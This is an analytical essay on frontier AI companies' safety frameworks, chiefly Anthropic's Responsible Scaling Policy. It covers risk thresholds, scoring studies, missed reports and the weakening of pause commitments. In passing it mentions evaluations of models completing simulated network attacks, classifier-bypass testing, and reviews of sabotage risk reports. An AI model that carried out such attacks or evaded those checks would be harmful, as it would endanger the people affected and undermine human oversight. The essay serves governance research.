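| Analyse and evaluate the risks | Protections and evaluation | A systematic search for risks, including those from combinations of abilities |
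| Treat the risks | Response | A level of risk that the safeguards have to reach |
| Monitor, review and report | Accountability | Reports to the people exposed before they are exposed |

Anthropic's 2023 text described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in a thousand, and he considered one in ten and one in a hundred alarming. METR had suggested setting a limit at the point where a model lets most people with a life-sciences degree perform as well as specialists with doctorates at developing a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of those people could do it, which nobody can answer without first deciding how much risk is too much.

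Campos also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, assuming that testers were no better at measuring abilities than in 2023. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. A 1% annual risk adds up to almost 10% over a decade. If the risk was that high, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling".

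This was an informal poll of unnamed acquaintances, so it is weak evidence about the real risk. Experience since then has not refuted it, either. If Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, was such a system, a 5% annual risk would still have left about a 93% chance of avoiding harm over the next eighteen months. Campos's stronger point was that the company had published no estimate of its own to compare with these.

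He proposed renaming the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and opening each one with a warning that it came from companies racing one another, that nobody could show it was sufficient, and that governments should not adopt it as law. Each policy would point to another document describing sufficient measures, which a company could promise to follow if all its large competitors did too. An independent panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts would estimate, for example, how likely China or Russia was to steal an ASL-3 model in a given year and what might follow, and would publish its methods. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy later made a similar separation between what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. It contains no risk threshold of the kind he wanted.

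Campos conceded that ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart were weak and needed a lot of work. He thought people could estimate the probability of poorly understood disasters because nuclear engineers had done so in the 1970s and had improved with practice. One frustrated reader replied that almost everyone in the debate agreed RSPs were insufficient, and that they disagreed about whether adopting RSPs would make better regulation easier. That reply does not address the policies' lack of thresholds, which any law that copied them would also lack.

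### Scoring the policies

Campos and his colleagues at SaferAI, which campaigns for this kind of risk management, then rated the companies in 2024 using all their public documents, including research papers. They judged Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision, which had less prescriptive safeguards, a step backwards.

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on the policy at about that time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his February 2026 post explaining the later rewrite, he argued for flexibility because AI changes quickly and a detailed promise can commit a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. Staff may then work to satisfy the wording instead of the purpose, he wrote, and people who come to resent the rules may turn against safety work altogether. SaferAI objects that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise without detail. A risk threshold could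 ease both problems, because a company could change its controls freely as long as it showed that the risk stayed below a fixed level.

SaferAI's later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only the text of the twelve published policies. It used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each criterion was scored from 0% to 100%, with lower scores for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

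Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Anthropic led because of its scores on governance and risk treatment. On risk analysis, the group of criteria that covers thresholds, it scored 21%, behind OpenAI's 28% and Meta's 27%. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as the maximum acceptable rate at which users bypass them.

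These scores measure how far each policy is from a standard that Campos and his colleagues adapted from practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A company with good safety habits scores badly if its policy document is thin. The researchers checked whether a policy contained a process, not whether the process would work, so a company that sets its thresholds too high to catch anything can still score well. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the February 2026 rewrite.

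One case from the study does not depend on the scoring. A draft of the policy of xAI, Elon Musk's company, contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and in August it published a final policy without them. The researchers do not claim to know why xAI removed them.

### Turning abilities into expected harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds and looked for minimum thresholds that all three could share. For misuse, they calculated the expected harm per year from one kind of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. Another factor accounts for how the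 company releases the model, since customers using it through a monitored service can do less damage than people who have the weights.

For cybercrime, they started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculated that offering the most advanced models to the public would add about $68 billion a year. They compared this with the $1 billion in property damage at which California's SB 53 counts a single incident as catastrophic.

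The gap is less decisive than it looks because the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. They assumed that AI would not help defenders at all. About 73% of the total comes from ordinary crime such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most advanced, and without that portion about $18 billion remains. They also acknowledge that they compared an annual total, made up mostly of small crimes, with a legal limit for one incident. The calculation shows that a company could write a risk threshold for cyberattacks, but it does not yet justify trusting a particular number.

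OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold describes what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's describes additional expected harm "at severe scale", so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, completed the attack in none. Anterola and colleagues propose that any complete attack within a fixed budget should trigger stronger safeguards at every company.

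### Biological weapons

The same researchers tried to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin. By then, Anthropic had been dealing with the problem for more than a year.

The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds in this area covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, after narrowing the security standard earlier that month. It had not found that the model crossed the threshold. According to Karnofsky, the company acted as a precaution because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The protections included classifiers of the kind it had planned in 2024 and limits on how fast data can leave the company's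 systems, which make the weights harder to steal.

More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its efforts to find out had included a randomized controlled trial, which he called well resourced, but the trial did not settle the question for him. He said its results were forthcoming and described neither its design nor its findings. He uses the term "grey zone" for the wide gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince others that it is high.

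Part of the difficulty is that a biological attack has many stages. Anterola and colleagues list six: choosing an agent and planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Language models help mostly with information, which matters most in planning, while later stages depend on physical materials and hands-on skill. Most existing tests measure the informational part. Researchers have no agreed way of testing AI for preparation and delivery, where the consequences could be greatest. They could also underestimate attackers, who may have several ways to acquire an agent and need only one to work.

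The same model ability can create very different amounts of risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a group of novices has a 20% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of completing everything after that, so its overall chance of success is 0.2%. A model that makes correct planning certain raises this to 1%. If one group tries every ten years and a successful attack would kill a million people, the model adds 800 expected deaths a year. If one group tries every thousand years, it adds eight. A test of the model's abilities would give the same result in both cases. Anterola and colleagues did not estimate the number of attempts or the harm, so they could not say which case is closer to the truth.

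OpenAI similarly said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached its High threshold for biological and chemical threats, but treated the model as High anyway. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of its own threshold for similar threats. The companies may all have been right, since these were different models, but outsiders could not check this by comparing the published thresholds.

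By April 2026 Anthropic had doubts about its own wording. In the report it published with Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold. The upper threshold concerns help for expert teams seeking weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic wrote that, if this threshold was read literally, many models already gave such teams significant help, but that a literal reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so on 26 May.

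The revision may have been a sensible correction of a badly written threshold, but Anthropic made it after models had crossed that threshold under its plain wording. If Anthropic had stated beforehand how much risk it would accept, readers could tell whether the revision raised that limit. SaferAI's researchers likewise argue that an explicit risk tolerance makes any weakening of standards visible.

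Campos and Karnofsky both accept that nobody can measure this risk well. Campos thought a company that cannot show a risk is acceptable has already failed, which would make the grey zone a reason to stop. Karnofsky thinks a company that stops on its own in the grey zone will look alarmist and persuade nobody. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would reach early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to convince governments to act. In May 2025 Anthropic did not have to choose between these positions, because it could add the safeguards and keep selling the model.

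### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Anthropic expected to face that choice at the next thresholds. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached the upper biological threshold, then called CBRN-4, or the upper AI research threshold, AI R&D-5. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

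Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have done the company extreme damage, and he thought the public would gain little. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wished the pressure were not there. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because their conclusions no longer trigger a pause.

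Karnofsky was arguing for a change he had spent a year promoting, and his family has a large stake in the company. Still, his admission was embarrassing for his employer, and Williams and Freund accept the point. The biological case fits it too. Anthropic was willing to treat the lower threshold as crossed, on incomplete evidence, when this meant installing classifiers and tightening security. This one case cannot show what the company would have done if crossing the threshold had required a pause.

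The AI research thresholds are harder to define and measure. Under the old policy, a model reached AI R&D-4 when it could do all the work of Anthropic's most junior remote researchers. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 was defined as a dramatic acceleration of progress, which Anthropic interpreted as fitting two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.0 kept only the AI R&D-5 description and removed the requirement to write an affirmative case.

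Anthropic was willing to examine its models' dangers in public while the old policy's burdensome thresholds were still in force, which suggests that the old incentive did not simply suppress bad news. METR reviewed a pilot sabotage risk report from Anthropic in October 2025, under that policy. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, also includes a review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at about the time the policy changed. That review was published sixteen days after version 3.0 took effect. This record does not rule out pressure on the narrower decision of whether a model had crossed a threshold. For Opus 4.6, the question of whether it had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold lost most of its practical importance when Anthropic deleted that threshold.

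When Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its remaining AI research threshold, meeting it no longer implied a pause. The declaration is what one would expect from Karnofsky's argument, since it is easier to declare a threshold met when doing so has milder consequences. But the models had also improved for nine months, and the company had revised the threshold in April and again in July, so the timing isn't enough to determine which change mattered most.

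Companies also disagree on how much acceleration is dangerous. Anthropic's February wording described progress at twice the 2018–2024 pace. One of OpenAI's thresholds is met when, for several months, improvements as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024. Anterola and colleagues think a shared minimum is possible here because it does not require anyone to estimate harm. Evaluators would measure AI progress, establish its usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. However, a break in the trend shows only after progress has sped up. Anthropic was more cautious in this respect, because it counted what it expected from future models when it declared its own threshold met.

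Besides removing the pause, another possible remedy for a company's reluctance to declare that a threshold has been crossed is to let someone outside the company decide. METR has taken a step toward this by reviewing what Anthropic's February and August Risk Reports say about automated research, but it published those reviews in May and November, and Anthropic still decides. Williams and Freund also point out that if Anthropic had kept and used the old escape clause, the company would have had a different reason to shade its findings. To go ahead, it would have had to argue that its model added little to the risk from competitors, even if it added a lot.

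### Painter's warning

Chris Painter, who was METR's policy director when version 3.0 came out and is now its president, had reviewed an early draft. He told TIME, as relayed in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, that he liked the emphasis on open risk reporting and on safety goals that outsiders can check. He also worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually without any one moment that sets off an alarm. If no fixed line requires a company to stop, each new model can be a little more dangerous than the last, and each decision to continue can seem reasonable.

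Painter does not appear to think the old thresholds were easy to measure. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which quotes the same interview, he took the change as a sign that Anthropic believed it needed to enter "triage mode" because ways of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Karnofsky agrees that measurement is the weak point. He fears that people will misjudge whether they have crossed a threshold if crossing it has severe consequences, while Painter fears that nobody will notice the danger growing if there is no threshold. Both can happen. Williams and Freund add that a Risk Report that disclosed unacceptable danger would not provoke the reaction that a pause would.

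The biological threshold gives Painter's view some support. Crossing it, even provisionally, led Anthropic to publish a report defending its ASL-3 safeguards, and Karnofsky says colleagues have since objected to proposed changes because the company would have to explain them in the next update. The threshold thus serves as a modest alarm that people inside the company respond to. By contrast, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold, which under the February rewrite required only that the company pursue the relevant goals on its own Roadmap.

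## Promised reports and definitions that came late or not at all

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but anyone can see whether a company has published a document it promised. A company can fail by breaking a rule in its own policy, such as one requiring a test or safeguard, by missing a deadline it set publicly, or by publishing a document with too little detail for anyone to check. Broken rules are usually the most serious because they may leave people unprotected, and a document without enough detail may hide one.

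### Rules that Anthropic broke

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it admitted that some of its tests for dangerous abilities had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. The company had also replaced the tasks that the 2023 policy listed for measuring a model's ability to act alone, but had not updated the policy. It called the old rule ambiguous on this point and said the new tests were better.

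A critic who compared the documents thought the 2023 policy clearly made those tasks part of the threshold for ASL-3, while Anthropic's test report on Claude 3 Opus treated them as only an early warning sign. The critic agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold and did not think the error was huge, but was troubled that Anthropic staff seemed not to understand it even after an explanation.

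Anthropic's second admission was more serious. In August 2026 it disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been missing from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. The gap lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosure, and The Next Web covered it under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including these classifiers. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, but Anthropic had not decided to exempt the contractors. It had failed to notice the gap, which makes this the clearest broken rule on the record.

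Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were other problems of this kind it didn't know about. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its first Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open, and it has now raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Readers could not have found the mistake from the February report. The Next Web reported that an outside tip in April led the company to a second failure on the same platforms, involving a few contractors at data-labelling firms.

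### The missing definition of ASL-4

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and its warning tests before training an ASL-3 model, a promise Habryka called an IOU. It came due in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The same day, freelance journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company's policy, updated eight days earlier, still contained no public definition of ASL-4. Yet Anthropic had announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for the new model. Lovely disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, which has also invested in Anthropic.

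An Anthropic spokesperson first told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After publication, the company added that its current policy did describe the abilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered the warning tests, and that the current policy did not include them.

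An Anthropic employee made a stronger version of the company's case online, arguing that the policy named two relevant thresholds, CBRN-4 for weapons and AI R&D-4 for automated research, and that the company had tested Opus 4 against both before releasing it and published the results. One critic who had relied on Lovely's article apologised and withdrew the charge. Another reader noticed that AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security and an argument that the model's goals were safe, which left the weapons threshold as the only clear case. A commenter on Lovely's article questioned whether Anthropic was obliged to have kept the promise yet, because it had applied the ASL-3 protections only as a precaution.

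Much of this dispute arose because "ASL" in 2023 could refer to either a model's dangerous abilities or the safeguards against them. By May 2025, Anthropic had done most of the work of describing the abilities that defined ASL-4, but it had not specified the safeguards. It never specified them in the form it had promised, because version 3.0 replaced higher safety levels with a general demand for strong arguments that a model is safe. Lovely was right about the safeguards and the tests, which Habryka and Greenblatt had cared about most.

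Seven months before Opus 4 appeared, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. It disclosed this in a document showing line-by-line changes to the policy, but according to Lovely, the main version history did not explicitly mention it.

Lovely found another date that Anthropic seemed to have missed. In May 2024 TIME, citing the company's general counsel and its incorporation documents, reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of five directors by November of that year. When Lovely wrote, the company's website listed only four directors. Anthropic had not answered his question about this before he published.

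### The companies that missed the Seoul deadline

The sixteen original signatories of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had until the next summit, which began in France on 10 February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded that most of the sixteen, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

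That is a stricter test than asking whether a document exists, since Meta had published a framework and xAI had published a draft. The list that METR kept in 2025, before xAI replaced its draft in August, shows how the signatories stood on the simpler test:

| Status | Among the original sixteen | Among the four that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
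| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax, NVIDIA |

Ten of the original sixteen had produced at least a draft. Of the seven companies in the bottom row, only NVIDIA had published a framework by the end of the year. The later signatories deserve some leniency, because the UK government added their names to its page only on 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due, while the original sixteen had nearly nine months.

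Spotting a missing framework is easy and requires no judgement about quality, but the governments that had collected the promises could not enforce them. The companies that missed the deadline also drew less criticism than Google, which had met it.

### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, though it described the model as its most capable. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) identified three promises that this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the results of its safety tests and, where it could responsibly disclose them, its tests for dangerous abilities. In October 2023 it accepted a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies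 with a similar requirement. At Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in them, though it could withhold information that would increase risk or was disproportionately sensitive commercially.

On 2 April a spokesperson told the reporters that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report, a six-page model card, came out on 16 April, a week after their article. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous abilities, and described one of them as "coming soon" without giving a date.

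Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". It lacked details such as the results of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he said Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or might have decided to hold back the results until every Google user had access to the model. Readers could not tell from the card which was true, and the first would be much worse. Before Google published the card, Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* had argued that outsiders could not know whether the company had tested anything.

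Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. It called the March release a preview, which would mean the full report was not yet due. It appears to have published a longer one in late June. In August, sixty British lawmakers still accused it of a breach of trust in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future reports and to name the outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model, its first clear answer to a question it had avoided in April.

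The preview argument is weak because a model that the public can use poses nearly the same risks whatever its maker calls it, and Google was already advertising this one's performance. Still, the pledges did not specify a number of days, so the complaint about the document's content is better supported. For about three months, people could use Google's best model but could not check its safety claims.

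Google's competitors did similar things that spring. OpenAI published the safety report on its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI issued no report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, noting that OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. But GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had reported some risks below the level that would block a release. Kahn and Nolan noted that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level.

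### How long OpenAI tested its models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess the risks of its newest models. Eight people familiar with the matter described the change and said the tests had also become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the article. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* compares the few days with the six months testers had for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who called the new pace "reckless".

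When Lovely asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson referred him to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, according to Obsolete, but did not address the number of days. None of the accounts identified a minimum testing period that OpenAI had promised, so the story does not show that the company broke a rule or missed a date. Shorter testing may also be partly innocent, since a company gets faster at tests it has run before. The case fits best with the thin documents, because a published test result means much less if readers can't tell how hard the testers looked. The public learned about the shorter testing from employees who talked to a newspaper.

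### Anthropic's schedule since February 2026

Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. It published the first in February 2026 under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on the 24th, and the second on 14 August, within the six-month limit. Each report must cover Anthropic's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covered them as of 15 July, exactly 30 days before. It ran to 186 pages and disclosed the missing classifiers. A third is due by the middle of February 2027.

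METR read a less redacted version of the August report and saw other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The policy asks for outside comments within 30 days when a full external review is compulsory. A report on models below the research threshold does not need such a review, so METR broke no deadline, but readers of the August report still waited almost three months to learn that METR doubted one of its conclusions.

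Anthropic's declaration to investors, filed five days later, may not make such reviews compulsory. The company requires a full external review when it has heavily redacted a report on a model it judges to be past the threshold. Zinner notes that on 9 November, the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Because the filing was based on future models, Anthropic could have met the threshold under the policy's wording without yet having a model that triggers the review.

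The non-binding goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap also have dates. On its roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing an internal study of its data retention on 29 March, and gave itself six weeks to set a follow-up goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May, before that deadline, it announced that it would not set one because other internal processes would continue the work. The same day, it postponed the first phase of its experimental security research from 15 May to 30 September. It had moved the staff and money to a broad programme of security improvements, which it thought would do more good, and early discussions had made it doubt that isolated computer networks were feasible within a year or two.

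Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company did complete one goal early, on 6 October instead of 1 January 2027. It had promised an internal system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic made the comparison itself. Moving a deadline ten days before it falls due, with a stated reason, is better than letting it pass in silence, but it also means that a goal can never be late if the company updates the page in time.

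On 5 November Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, also promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of its research and where it stood against its policy. He was responding to METR's finding that AI was speeding up the company's development. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" of METR's analysis and that this made it harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but it will apply to more and more of what readers need as AI does more of the research.

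### What the law now requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. A reporting delay like the one after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release would probably now violate that law.

California's SB 53 does not turn every promise in a responsible scaling policy (RSP) into a legal duty. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents and calls its RSP voluntary. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as the statute defines it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, complains that Anthropic was the first to create a separate, weaker framework for compliance, and that this framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists the charge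 along with others that Anthropic's chief executive answered at length. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break the internal-use promises in its RSP without breaking the promises that California can enforce.

The state rules may not last, either. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress, which later leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than an earlier federal proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill.

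### Whether a visible lapse counts in a policy's favour

Defenders of RSPs can reply that critics caught many of these failures because the companies had put their commitments in writing. Lovely, for example, could criticize a 2025 release by quoting a sentence from 2023. He also thought Anthropic was following through on most of its commitments. A reader of his article considered companies far worse if they neither admit the risks nor make reasonable efforts to reduce them.

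Mowshowitz (2026) gives this defence more weight because he used to doubt it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports. He said Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would admit all of them. His view depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst.

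The argument is strongest where a promise is precise and the missing item is public, as with the ASL-4 tests. It is weaker for Google, whose critics relied on pledges to governments rather than on its Frontier Safety Framework. The classifier gap also gives it little support, because critics could cite the policy's rule only after Anthropic told them about a failure that had lasted eleven months. Anthropic's procedures don't guarantee that it will tell them next time. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates, but when the company confirms a breach that endangers safety, it "may" inform the public and does not have to. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover whether those procedures made anyone safer.

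Counting lapses also penalises the companies that promise the most. Anthropic's broken and abandoned promises make up much of this record because it made many specific ones, while Mistral AI, which has no framework, can be accused of missing one deadline. A company can get a cleaner record by promising less, and Anthropic's promises about ASL-4 became less specific between 2023 and 2026.

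## Whether a policy its author can rewrite is a commitment

Unlike missing a deadline, which anyone can verify, rewriting a rule before it applies does not technically violate the policy. But it leaves people who relied on the old rule no better off than if Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic rewrote its tests for ASL-4 this way, then its security standard in May 2025, and finally its pledge to pause. Critics call the last change a broken promise, while defenders answer that the company had always kept the right to change its policy.

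Part of the trouble is the word "commitment", which people have used for promises of very different strength. A company that publishes a safety policy might be offering any of four things:

- A commitment, in which the company gives up the option of changing its mind because the promise has become expensive. Outsiders can plan around it, and they have a fair complaint if the company drops it, even for good reasons.
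- A conditional commitment, which holds only while some stated condition does, such as competitors taking similar precautions. Outsiders can plan around it if they can tell whether the condition still holds.
- A statement of intent, which describes the company's present plans. Outsiders can expect the plans to be sincere and can expect to hear when they change, but they have no complaint about the change itself.
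- An internal rule, which staff must follow until the people in charge change it by the proper procedure. Outsiders can expect staff to obey the current text, but they cannot expect the same text next year.

A commitment and an internal rule can have the same wording. Suppose a company promises to have strong security before it trains a dangerous model, and the security is late. If the promise is a commitment, the company waits, but if it is an internal rule, the board can redefine "strong security" so that training continues without anyone breaking the rule.

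### The pledge in three versions

The 2023 wording was strong. Anthropic wrote in bold type that following its safety levels "implies that we commit to pause the scaling", or to hold back new releases, if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky now describes the old pledge as "implied", but the sentence uses "implies" to introduce an explicit commitment. A list elsewhere in the policy also includes a promise, without that verb, to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the measures for containing it. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

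Anthropic repeated this to the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the government's policy proposals. The company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

In the first version, Anthropic said it would judge a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI. It might move a model to a lower safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because other companies had released equally dangerous models. Anthropic said this was to avoid a race to the bottom, and wrote that another company's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was for an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer. METR, which had advised Anthropic, had suggested a wider exception in its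 own outline.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. Williams and Freund quote the new footnote, under which the company might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. People came to call this an escape clause, and it made the pledge conditional. Anthropic's page of policy updates has a long entry for that date, covering planned safeguards and past shortfalls, but it does not mention the wider exception.

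Under the second version of its policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could argue for weaker ones. Under version 3.0, it starts with the safeguards it already has and adds stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

| Version | Promise about pausing | When competitors' behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Commitment to pause training or delay release | Only in an extreme emergency |
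| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Same pledge, with a broader exception in a footnote | When a competitor has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (2026) | None | At the outset, because stronger safeguards depend on competitors adopting them or on a clear lead |

Suppose Anthropic is about to train a model past a threshold, its safeguards are a year away, and a competitor with weak safeguards is three months behind. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic has to stop, unless the competitor is reckless enough to count as an emergency. Under the second, it can lower its safeguards and continue while it lobbies for regulation, if it argues that the competitor is about to pass the threshold. Under the third, it can continue without making that argument, but it has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report.

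If the competitor is three years behind, all three versions point towards strengthening safeguards first. The second and third versions differ most when the competitor is too far behind to excuse Anthropic under the old footnote but too close for Anthropic to claim a clear lead. In the first example, the change that mattered came in October 2024, sixteen months before newspapers reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge.

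Williams and Freund say this is one reason the 2026 rewrite troubled them less than it did others. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks their view understates the change. He read the old exception as meant for emergencies, whereas the new policy makes restraint depend on what other companies do from the start. Both readings fit the second version. Its exception was broad enough to cover the situation Anthropic was likely to face, but Anthropic put it in a footnote and kept describing the whole policy as a public commitment.

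In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the policy had always warned that the company might revise away key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. This is true from October 2024 onward. In the thirteen months before that, the only language of this kind was the emergency clause, and the passage about other companies' models implied the opposite.

### The security standard of May 2025

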